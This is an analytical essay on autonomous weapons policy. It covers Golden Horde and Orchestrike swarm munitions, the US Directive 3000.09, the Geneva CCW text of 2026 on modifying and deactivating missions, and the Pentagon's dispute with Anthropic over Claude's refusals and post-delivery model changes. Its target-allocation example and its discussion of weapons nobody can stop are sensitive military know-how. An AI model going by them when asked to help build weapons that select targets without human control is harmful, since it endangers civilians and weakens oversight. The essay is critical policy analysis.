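In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to AFRL (2021), a ground station joined the radio network and sent the bombs a new high-priority target. Two bombs then hit a single target together, and two others made a timed attack on separate targets. AFRL does not say what the remaining two did, although Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* says the bombs struck every planned target.

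The message from the ground station was the closest Golden Horde came to the redirection a Tomahawk controller can perform. It let a person make a choice during the flight, though software may still have decided which bombs to send. In the two earlier tests, the network seems to have linked only the bombs, so nobody could have used it to give them a new target.

Twelve bombs in three tests is a small sample. AFRL's announcements give no miss distances and mention no attempt to jam the bombs' own radios. The only target sensor AFRL describes is the one for detecting jammers, so somebody had probably supplied the coordinates of the other targets. The tests show that software can assign targets according to rules, but not that it can distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry.

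### From Golden Horde to later missiles

The Air Force had planned to fly the bombs alongside a networked version of a decoy missile, but AFRL cancelled those flights in early 2021. That June, General Arnold Bunch, who led Air Force Materiel Command, said that Golden Horde would not become a "program of record", meaning a formal programme with its own place in the budget. He told reporters that live tests are costly and that the service wanted to try out ideas in simulation first, according to Defense News (2021). Defense Daily's *No Plans to Add New Vanguards in Short Term, AFRL Commander Says* reports that Congress had a different concern, that the programme was too mature to receive science funding.

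The work moved to the Colosseum, a simulation environment where companies could test their own cooperative weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force official said in late 2022 that Golden Horde was "coming to closure" and that its lessons were going to the Colosseum and to a new programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters.

American plans for cheap cruise missiles have since revived the idea. The Aviationist's *Rusty Dagger Extended Range Attack Munition Tested from F-16* (2026) quotes budget documents for the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles that include flight demonstrations of data links and "collaborative autonomy behaviors". This capability is planned but untested. TWZ reported in July 2026 that the Air Force intends to buy 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles in five years, including some from this family. If even a fraction of them cooperate, writing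 playbooks will become routine staff work.

More is public about how Orchestrike, the European equivalent, would behave. The missile maker MBDA is developing this software for its small SPEAR cruise missile. According to Aviation Week, if a defender shoots down one missile, the others can reassign the priority targets, and they can also change route to avoid air defences. An MBDA spokesperson suggested to Airforce Technology that missiles could switch targets until about 20 seconds before impact. SPEAR is not yet in service on Britain's F-35Bs. In July 2026 Janes reported an aim to have it certified for integration by the end of the year, so that full testing could begin.

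In an announcement reprinted as ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024), MBDA promises that Orchestrike will keep "a human operator in the loop". This could mean that the pilot approves each new target, or only that the pilot sets limits in advance. AIN (2024) suggests the latter when it says the weapons operate "within the boundaries of human operator input".

A pilot's approval would provide little control if the weapons switched targets 20 seconds before impact. An F-35 can carry eight SPEARs internally. If all eight switched at that point and each needed 3 seconds to steer clear, as in the Brimstone example, the pilot would have 17 seconds to review eight new targets, or about two seconds for each. A pilot who had studied all the possible targets before take-off might manage that, but nobody could assess an unfamiliar one so quickly.

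### Four bombs, three targets and a jammer that goes silent

AFRL gives two reasons for calling Golden Horde weapons "semi-autonomous". In its report on the first test, it says that they qualify because they follow predefined rules and use only approved plays. By that standard Harpy would also be semi-autonomous, since it never departs from its signal library. In a later fact sheet, AFRL makes the stronger promise that the weapons will engage only "targets or specific target groups" that a human has already selected. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a group, since "all launchers in the zone" is a target class rather than a specific target, such as a particular missile battery in a particular field.

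In an invented example of such rules, planners load three targets and give each a value: a GPS jammer (A) worth 12, a missile launcher (B) worth 8, and a fuel lorry parked in a farmyard (C) worth 3. Each bomb has a 50% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. The first bomb sent to a target adds half the target's value to the expected total destroyed, and each further bomb adds half as much as the one before.

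| Target | Value | First bomb adds | Second adds | Third adds | Fourth adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, jammer | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B, launcher | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, fuel lorry | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The rule is to send each bomb where it adds most. With four bombs, the largest gains are 6, 4, 3 and 2, so two bombs head for the jammer, two for the launcher and none for the lorry.

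When the bombs are halfway there, the jammer's crew switch it off. The seekers lose it, and under the loaded rules a silent jammer no longer counts as a target, so two bombs are free. Their best remaining uses are the lorry, which adds 1.5, and a third strike on the launcher, which adds 1. Switching off the jammer therefore causes a bomb to hit the farmyard several kilometres away.

The zone, the values and the method of calculation were the same at impact as at take-off, so the software never exceeded its mission parameters. Moyes's proposed ban on target profiles that change during use would not have affected this attack. But the target selected under those rules did change during the flight, and that change is what matters to the people in the farmyard.

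### When did a human choose the lorry?

If planners put this particular lorry on the list after studying pictures of the farmyard, a human chose it before launch, but only as a possible target, and the software then assigned a bomb to it. This is acceptable if the planners judged an attack on the lorry as carefully as if they had meant to carry it out. They also have to allow for the number of bombs each target could receive. In the example, three bombs hit the launcher instead of two. If the lorry had driven off as well, all four would have hit the launcher, which may be too many if there are houses nearby.

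Four bombs can be divided among three targets in 15 ways, but planners may only need to judge each target separately, assuming it receives the most bombs the rules allow. This shortcut fails when the value of one target depends on whether another is destroyed. Suppose the attack was meant to clear a path for aircraft that rely on GPS. If the jammer survives, the aircraft may not come, and destroying the lorry may achieve much less than the planners assumed. Under the law, military advantage depends on the circumstances at the time, but the 3 in the file was an estimate for circumstances that no longer hold.

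Now suppose the lorry was not on the list. The planners had only given fuel lorries in general a value of 3, and a bomb with a suitable camera found this one on the way. In that case people chose only a target class and a zone, as they do with Harpy, and no human chose this particular lorry. The Golden Horde test bombs probably could not have done this, but the programme's aims allowed for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Test Weapons Swarming Software in October* describes swarms that attack whatever matches criteria given to the software, and Taylor's priorities were meant for targets that planners did not know about.

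Under the arrangement tested in May 2021, an officer at a ground station could also see the lorry and send its position to the bombs. A human would then be choosing the target after launch.

"Within mission parameters" would accurately describe all three strikes, even the bombs of December 2020 that fell on the failsafe location. The phrase means that the software followed its instructions. To tell whether a person chose the target, a reader needs to know whether the parameters contained a list of objects or a description of them. That difference also matters for the clause in the Geneva text of September 2026 on changes made by the system.

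Responsibility for the strike on the farmyard would rest largely with whoever set the values and whoever approved them. A value of 5 for the lorry would have sent a bomb there from the start, and a value below 1 would have spared the lorry even after the jammer went silent. A planner may think of the number as a ranking without realising that it also determines when the lorry is hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires somebody to understand both. Investigators could rerun the calculation from the mission file, but, as with Harpy, only if someone had recorded what the seekers detected.

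## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It sets rules for how the armed forces design and test such weapons and specifies which ones need approval from senior officials, but it does not ban them. AFRL used the directive's language when it promised that Golden Horde's bombs would engage only "targets or specific target groups" that a human had selected.

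The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Meanwhile, it is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

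### What the operator has selected

The latest public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". A ship's defensive gun counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still track possible targets, rank the selected ones and steer the weapon to impact.

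The 2012 version did not define "specific target group." The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, and excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, calls this the most significant clarification in the revision. The definition also settles the question that AFRL's promise left open. A missile battery that planners have located can be a specific target group, but "all launchers in the zone" cannot. Bombs sent to search for any launcher would therefore be autonomous weapons, however strict their playbook.

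The directive explicitly classifies fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch, provided crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets in its "acquisition basket". The basket is the area the seeker can search when it switches on.

Suppose a seeker searches a circle with a radius of 400 metres, centred on the spot where the crew last saw a tank. The tank is driving at 36 kilometres an hour, or 10 metres per second. After a 20-second flight, it is at most 200 metres from the centre and the seeker should find it. After 60 seconds, it could be 600 metres away, and a different vehicle may have driven into the circle. The missile's software is the same in both cases, so whether the weapon engages only what its operator selected depends on the range at which the crew fires and on how many other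 vehicles are nearby.

The table applies the definitions to weapons from earlier sections, as if American forces owned all of them.

| Weapon and use | What the operator has selected | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm Shadow against a bunker | One building | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Radar-guided Brimstone against a column the crew has found | A particular formation | Semi-autonomous | No, if this is its only intended use |
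| The same missile sent to search an area for armoured vehicles | A target class | Autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy | A target class | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun against incoming missiles, with a supervisor | A target class | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Sea mine | A target class | Outside the directive | No |

A weapon can therefore avoid senior review even though nobody can stop it after launch. The directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits something its users did not mean to attack, and it relies on the operator to do this by selecting the target. An early Shahed would also count as semi-autonomous, because it flies to a fixed coordinate. Relying on the operator's selection makes sense for a flight of 20 seconds, but less sense for the Shahed's three-hour flight, during which people could arrive at the coordinate.

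### Who reviews a weapon, and who can skip the review

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must be reviewed twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary in charge of research at the first review and the under secretary in charge of acquisition at the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they also check that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

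A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review. An approved weapon also needs it after a substantial change to its algorithms, its targets or where commanders mean to use it. Programme offices must also document why a weapon is exempt. Scharre describes this as a box to check that the earlier procurement process lacked.

The revision also loosened some rules. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks were already exempt from senior approval if they targeted equipment and not people. Under the 2012 version, they also had to be in the same place as the people they protected, who could walk over and switch off a malfunctioning weapon. Scharre points out that the revision dropped this condition and also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

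The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, all three reviewers had to request the waiver, but now one official can request it. The 2012 waiver expressly left the legal review in place. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, though another paragraph of the directive still requires legal reviews. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notification of these waivers.

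According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials in practice do not discuss which weapons have gone through the review or will go through it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, which makes it hard to judge how well it works.

### What a weapon has to do after launch

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre concludes from the change that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and area.

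A weapon without a data link cannot request operator input, so it has to end the engagement. Brimstone's self-destruct point is a simple way of meeting the requirement. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a Harpy that circled for nine hours over a whole province would comply if its commander intended that. The limits also do not account for civilians who enter the area during the permitted time.

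Since 2023, testing has had to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave in this way, a slightly softer standard than the earlier requirement to "ensure" it.

Another passage seems to require much more, because it incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If that principle applied to every AI-guided missile in flight, it would rule out any without a link or a reliable way to detect its own errors. The department presumably does not read it so strictly, because the directive treats fire-and-forget missiles as routine.

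### The missing rule on lost communications

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contains the explicit American rule on lost communication links, which the 2023 version omits. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as a drone carrying missiles. If communications failed or deteriorated, the system was not to select and engage any target that an authorised human had not already selected. A drone could continue towards a target its pilot had marked, as drones with pixel lock do in Ukraine, but could not look for another.

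The omission probably matters less than it seems, because both texts require a similar panel of senior officials to review such a design. Under the 2012 text, senior officials could still approve a semi-autonomous weapon that broke the rule. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it also needs senior review.

Even so, the old sentence was somewhat useful because an engineer could read it and know what the software must not do. Engineers now have to work that out from two definitions and an exemption. The 2023 text mentions "communications degradation" only as one possible cause of failure, alongside jamming and decoys. Neither version specifies what the drone should do instead of attacking, such as fly home, circle or destroy itself.

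### Judgement without control

The best-known sentence in the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision did not change that sentence. Scharre calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and says that changing it would have been very significant.

American diplomats have long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use a weapon, and does not require them to steer it. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. The paper's example is an operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively approves the strikes it recommends, and so exercises hardly any judgment. A commander who studies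 a target for a week and then fires a homing missile has exercised a great deal of judgment, and the homing makes the missile more likely to hit the intended target.

The argument is right that giving someone a button guarantees very little, and it explains why the directive can accept a Storm Shadow missile. But control after launch may still be necessary, because even a careful judgement can go out of date before impact. The directive addresses this problem by limiting time and area, which works only if commanders set the limits tightly.

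The word "appropriate" is also a weakness because it sets no minimum, which makes the standard difficult to violate. The directive could have included a few minimums for different uses. Its defenders can argue that any fixed minimum would be wrong for some weapons, since a supervisor who had to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles would be too slow to save the ship, but that is a good reason to vary the minimum by use.

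### Critics on several sides

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the revision did not radically alter the 2012 policy and so kept many of its weaknesses. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, also described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

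Others thought the old directive's main problem was confusion. According to an analysis for Lawfare, the directive's lack of clarity had "cast a shadow" over the development of new technology. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* defends the basic approach, partly because dozens of militaries already use some autonomous weapons, such as missile defences, without much controversy. Neither reply answers the objection that the policy permits too much.

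The update ordered in 2026 has reopened the argument. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that hurried changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might cause such an accident by manipulating an inadequately tested weapon. A host country might then close its bases to American forces. The presidential memorandum's case for speed is that bureaucracy has slowed the adoption of AI while competitors have gone ahead. That could justify dropping duplicate paperwork, but it is a poor argument for testing less, because an unreliable weapon does not help against a competitor.

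The memorandum itself might lead to stricter rules in one respect, because it requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If officials applied this to individual weapons in flight, many fire-and-forget weapons with AI guidance would not meet the requirement. But officials could instead apply it only to the software as a whole, between missions.

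Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, which would count software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The directive currently applies only to weapon systems, so it can exclude a program that suggests a thousand targets a day while covering a small drone with a warhead.

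This gap is real, but a broader definition would create another problem. If every intelligence database and mapping tool counted as a weapon system, three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon would have to review them all, and might not review any of them well. A weapons review would probably not have found the outdated label behind the Minab strike.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerns software of this kind. It also involves a participant that the two locks leave out, the AI model's supplier, which may be able to change the model after the military has started using it.

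The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use it for "all lawful purposes", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

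That denial resolves little, because a person activates every autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, so some human is always involved. The directive allows such weapons after review, so Anthropic was asking for more than American policy requires. A government can reasonably object to a private company setting limits on lawful military operations, but the company can also reasonably decline to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe, leaving the government to buy from somebody else.

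Trump and Hegseth went beyond changing suppliers on 27 February and 3 March, when they designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In court, government lawyers described a much narrower restriction, under which contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even as a tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

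Hegseth relied on two laws, so there are two cases. In California, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing, and that any federal contractor could be next. The judge there called the government's record "slim". In August the court found that the designation in that case was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

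The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

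A supplier can have this influence before delivery, through training that determines which requests the model will refuse. After delivery, the supplier can change the model's behaviour with an update, and if the model runs on the supplier's computers, it can also add filters or cut off access. If the model runs on a closed government network, someone in government may have to install any change. The size of the risk depends on these arrangements.

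Changes after delivery are the more serious problem. A commander who knows from the contract that a model will not help with certain tasks can plan around that, as with a missile's range. If the supplier alters the model during a campaign without telling anyone, the commander is relying on a system that nobody in the chain of command has tested or understands. Strategic Air Command worried about a destruct command for similar reasons.

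But other suppliers present the same risk and the same unpredictability that troubled Katsas and Rao. Labelling one company a risk does not stop its competitors from updating their models. The government can answer that it has less reason to trust a supplier that has already refused some uses. Yet a company that states its limits openly gives its customer more warning than one that agrees to everything and later changes its mind.

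The presidential memorandum of June 2026 has a better remedy, because it applies to every company. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's "knowledge and approval". Suppliers can still correct faults, as they must, because the directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram autonomous weapons quickly. The supplier writes the change, and the government tests it and decides whether to install it. The UN text of September 2026 has related wording on changes to a weapon's mission. The memorandum does not cover refusals that are already in the model on delivery, which the government has to find by testing or settle in the contract.

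Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the September ruling still stood.

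## The Geneva text of September 2026 on changing and stopping a mission

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a text on lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus. The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The experts' task was to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The text is therefore not binding, but it could serve as a first draft of a treaty. Three of its provisions directly concern missions fixed at launch. They cover which weapons count as autonomous, whether a weapon may change its own mission, and how it can be deactivated.

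The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, built the text from a single draft that delegations revised for about two years. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the later versions, from a "rolling text" of December 2025 through drafts of 7 July and 3 September to the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph numbers differ between versions. Speech-recognition software produced the UN's transcripts of the meetings, which contain mistakes. In one transcript, a Mexican proposal about which weapons to exclude seems to be missing the word "not".

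### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still fits this description if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without that sentence, the owner of a Harpy could argue that the weapon falls outside the description because people choose its targets when they write the signal library.

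By the time the experts met for their last session, on 31 August, the draft had a further sentence excluding weapons when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. This excludes most fire-and-forget missiles, and some delegations thought it excluded too much.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegates spent much of the first day on where to put the word "specific". The chair, In den Bosch, proposed "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". The British crews who fired radar-guided Brimstones at a column near Sabha in 2011 had determined a specific group but not specific targets within it, so they were using an autonomous weapon under the second wording but not under the chair's.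 The difference would matter if a lorry carrying a family joined such a column while the missiles were in the air.

Bangladesh argued that human control should extend to individual targets, not just to a category, and Mexico proposed dropping the word "group". In den Bosch, the chair, replied that he had chosen the word order because the alternative would treat every member of the group as a separate target and make "group" superfluous. His version is easier for armies to accept, since nobody can assign each missile in a salvo to a particular tank, but it leaves the final choice of target to software.

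In den Bosch read an explanation into the record on 4 September, before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the people behind the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon counts as autonomous if they give it only a category or class and it selects which objects within that to strike. The American directive makes almost the same distinction, between launchers that planners have located and any launcher in a zone.

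Ireland raised a different objection, calling the exclusion a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil had suggested tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and several delegations supported this. That afternoon In den Bosch added the words "and the moment of engagement" to address weapons that lie dormant long after people have set their targets.

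Suppose a drone hides near a particular bridge for a month and strikes when a tank drives onto it. The bridge is a specific target, but nobody has determined the moment of the strike, so the added words would make the drone count as autonomous. An early Shahed on a three-hour flight to a power station would not count, because its launch time more or less fixes its arrival. The phrase therefore covers long waits but not long flights, although Ireland's concern applies to both. In a later United Nations transcript, Germany thought "circumstances" might fit better. In den Bosch was still working on the paragraph on 3 September, and the explanation recorded the next day does not address timing.

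The explanation does settle another dispute, in which India wanted the text to cover weapons "designed to" select targets. In den Bosch recorded that the group had not adopted this, and that the test is a system's capability, whatever its purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore can't exempt a weapon from the text by describing its autonomous mode as secondary.

This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion, which depends on what people do in a particular attack. A dual-mode Brimstone is capable of finding its own target on every flight, even when the crew is guiding it by laser. In den Bosch said only that delegations should read the sentences together. The most sensible reading is probably that the text covers the Brimstone because of its capability, but excludes a particular attack if the crew chooses the vehicle to hit. Under that reading, states would still have to consider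 the radar mode when they design and test the missile.

Czechia had the opposite concern, that the text might automatically cover air and missile defences. Under the chair's explanation it probably does, because a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles has nothing more specific than a target class. But the text regulates the weapons it covers and prohibits only some of them, and the December draft leaves room to exclude certain types later.

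### A mission the weapon may not change

The December draft says states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during use. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that "significantly" was already causing concern in January, when In den Bosch consulted observers. The word is a problem because it allows a weapon to make some changes to its own mission and does not specify which.

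On 3 September, In den Bosch presented a revised draft that used "material" throughout. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that words such as "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity".

"Material" is also imprecise, but lawyers have more practice with it. In contract law and elsewhere, a fact is usually material if it could have affected somebody's decision. For a weapon, the test would be whether the people who approved the attack might have decided differently if they had known about the change. "Significantly" seems to refer to the size of the change. Suppose planners approve a circular search area with a radius of 5 kilometres, and the software extends the radius by 50 metres. An increase of 1 percent hardly sounds significant, but it adds a ring of about 1.6 square kilometres. If there is a village in that ring, the change is plainly material.

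Neither word makes clear what a change should be compared with. A weapon might strike when it is 90 percent confident of a match and lower that threshold by one point every hour it finds nothing. No single step looks important, but after nine hours it would strike at 81 percent. Each change should be compared with the last settings a human approved. If it is compared only with the previous hour's settings, a weapon could drift far from its mission without ever making a material change.

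Machine learning raises a similar difficulty, because a parameter's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The mission file may still list "military lorries" after the software has learned to recognise them by a canvas cover that farmers also use. The December draft mentions learning explicitly, so it presumably covers this case. Moyes's proposed ban on target profiles that change during use has the same aim, but without the allowance for small changes.

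On the last evening Türkiye, which Watts and Bode list among Harpy's users, stated for the record that the clause, by then paragraph 36(d), does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including functions for self-protection and navigation. In den Bosch promised to include the statement in the record and asked whether anyone else wanted to speak. Nobody did, but the report was still unfinished and delegations had another session that night, so their silence is weak evidence that they agreed.

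Türkiye's reading of the wording is hard to fault. A missile that steers around a hill has not changed its mission, and no one would want a rule that treats this as a change. But the same reading permits everything Golden Horde did. The bomb described earlier, which switched from a silent jammer to a lorry in a farmyard, was following values that planners had loaded, so under this reading it modified nothing. If the parameters are wide enough, the clause has no effect. For example, a weapon ordered to attack any vehicle in a province until Sunday has hardly any limits that it could exceed.

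"Self-protection" needs more care than navigation. It may mean only that a drone turns away from an approaching missile, but it could also mean that the drone attacks the radar tracking it, if planners have loaded a rule that permits this. The drone would then be striking a target no human had chosen.

A different clause of the text offers a remedy for wide parameters. Under the December draft, states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The draft gives no figures for these limits. If a commander takes them seriously, the clause on changes becomes meaningful, because the software then has definite parameters to leave unchanged.

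### A weapon that nobody can stop

The clause on changes limits how a weapon's software may alter its mission, but does not require that an operator be able to alter it. A Harpy without a data link complies, since neither its software nor a person can change what it searches for after launch. In a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised this part of the draft as an assurance that "only a human can change" the target and mission parameters. Even in that stricter form, the clause would not oblige anyone to build a weapon that a human can redirect.

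The operator's power to intervene comes up only in the provision on deactivation. Under the December draft, states should ensure that the weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or have a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising themselves. The "and/or" makes either measure sufficient, so a weapon that nobody can call back complies if it destroys itself when its time runs out, even nine hours after launch.

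The clause was still in the draft when the last session began, and Human Rights Watch listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the points to keep. In den Bosch mentioned no change to deactivation when he went through the main changes on 3 September. Delegations then discussed the surrounding paragraphs in an informal evening session. On 4 September, neither In den Bosch, in his recorded explanation, nor Türkiye, in its statement, mentioned deactivation. If the "or" is still in the final report, a state can comply with the text while buying a weapon that no human can stop.

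The ICRC did not press for more either. Its earlier position paper had asked for self-destruction plus a backup in weapons that users cannot deactivate. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the measures on human control as they were, and its two proposed additions concerned targets. The ICRC's reasons were probably tactical. A requirement for human deactivation would have affected weapons that several participating states already own, and any one of those states could have blocked the report.

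A timer is a poor substitute for an off switch because it cannot stop the weapon early for a ceasefire or a convoy of refugees. Whether an order to deactivate is "timely" also depends on the weapon. An order that takes ten minutes to pass through headquarters may be timely for a Harpy with a link, but it is useless for any missile whose whole flight lasts 20 seconds.

Neither clause applies to a weapon that falls outside the definition. The table is based on the December wording of the two clauses and In den Bosch's explanation of the definition.

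| Weapon and use | Does the text cover it? | Can its software change the mission? | How it could meet the clause on deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm Shadow against a bunker | No | No | Clause does not apply |
| Early Shahed against a power station | No | No | Clause does not apply |
| Harpy without a link | Yes | No | Only by disabling or destroying itself |
| Golden Horde bombs sent to find any launcher in a zone | Yes | Only within loaded rules | By a command from the ground, if linked, or automatically |
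| Ship's gun against incoming missiles | Yes | No | The operator switches it off |

So the text contains nothing about stopping the Storm Shadow or the Shahed, the two weapons in the table with a specific target. Like the American directive, it relies on the choice of target, no matter how long the flight lasts.

A better clause would require a human to be able to deactivate the weapon wherever feasible, with the automatic mechanism as a fallback. Armies would object that a communications link costs money, can reveal the weapon's position and gives the enemy a signal to jam or imitate. Those objections justify including the word "feasible", but not treating a timer as equivalent to a person who can call off the attack.

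### Mines and torpedoes in 1907

States made this kind of bargain in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which dealt with the autonomous weapons of its day, contact mines that explode when any ship touches them. It banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they missed their target.

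The convention did not require that a human be able to stop any of these weapons. Nobody could have sent a signal to a drifting mine in 1907, so the delegates relied on the weapon's mechanism, as the second half of the Geneva clause does. Their rule was stricter in one respect, because it set a limit of one hour. That was long enough for a ship to get clear of its pursuers, but too short for mines to spread along a trade route. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts less than 4 kilometres in an hour.

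The same one-hour limit would restrict a flying weapon much less. A loitering weapon travelling at 180 kilometres an hour, the speed of a Shahed, covers 4 kilometres in 80 seconds and could reach a different city within the hour. A modern version of the rule would need to limit area as well as time.

The Hague rule also had the merit of counting time from the loss of control, whereas most self-destruct timers run from launch. Under a 1907-style rule, a drone would have to disable itself within a set time after losing its link. Armies would resist this because an enemy with a jammer could then stop every attack, an objection that came up in Ukraine. The delegates of 1907 did not face that problem, because an enemy could not make a minelayer lose control from a distance. Such a rule would suit a drone that is still searching better than one whose pilot has already marked a target.

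The convention also had familiar weaknesses. It applied only when every country fighting in a war had joined it. States that did not yet have the required mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

### How far beyond existing law

The delegations disagreed mainly over whether autonomous weapons need new rules. Russia thinks they do not. At a preparatory meeting after the adoption, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions. He also said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. On that view, a state may regard fixing the parameters before launch as enough control.

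The United States was more accommodating in tone. On 3 September its delegate welcomed the overall approach and said the main remaining task was to state the law accurately, so that the text would not present something as a legal rule when it is not one. This is a reasonable demand in a group whose members have joined different treaties, but it also tends to push anything new into the recommendations. The December draft uses "should" for the measures on mission parameters and deactivation. Türkiye's list of paragraphs that contain "must", which it said was incomplete, omits paragraph 36.

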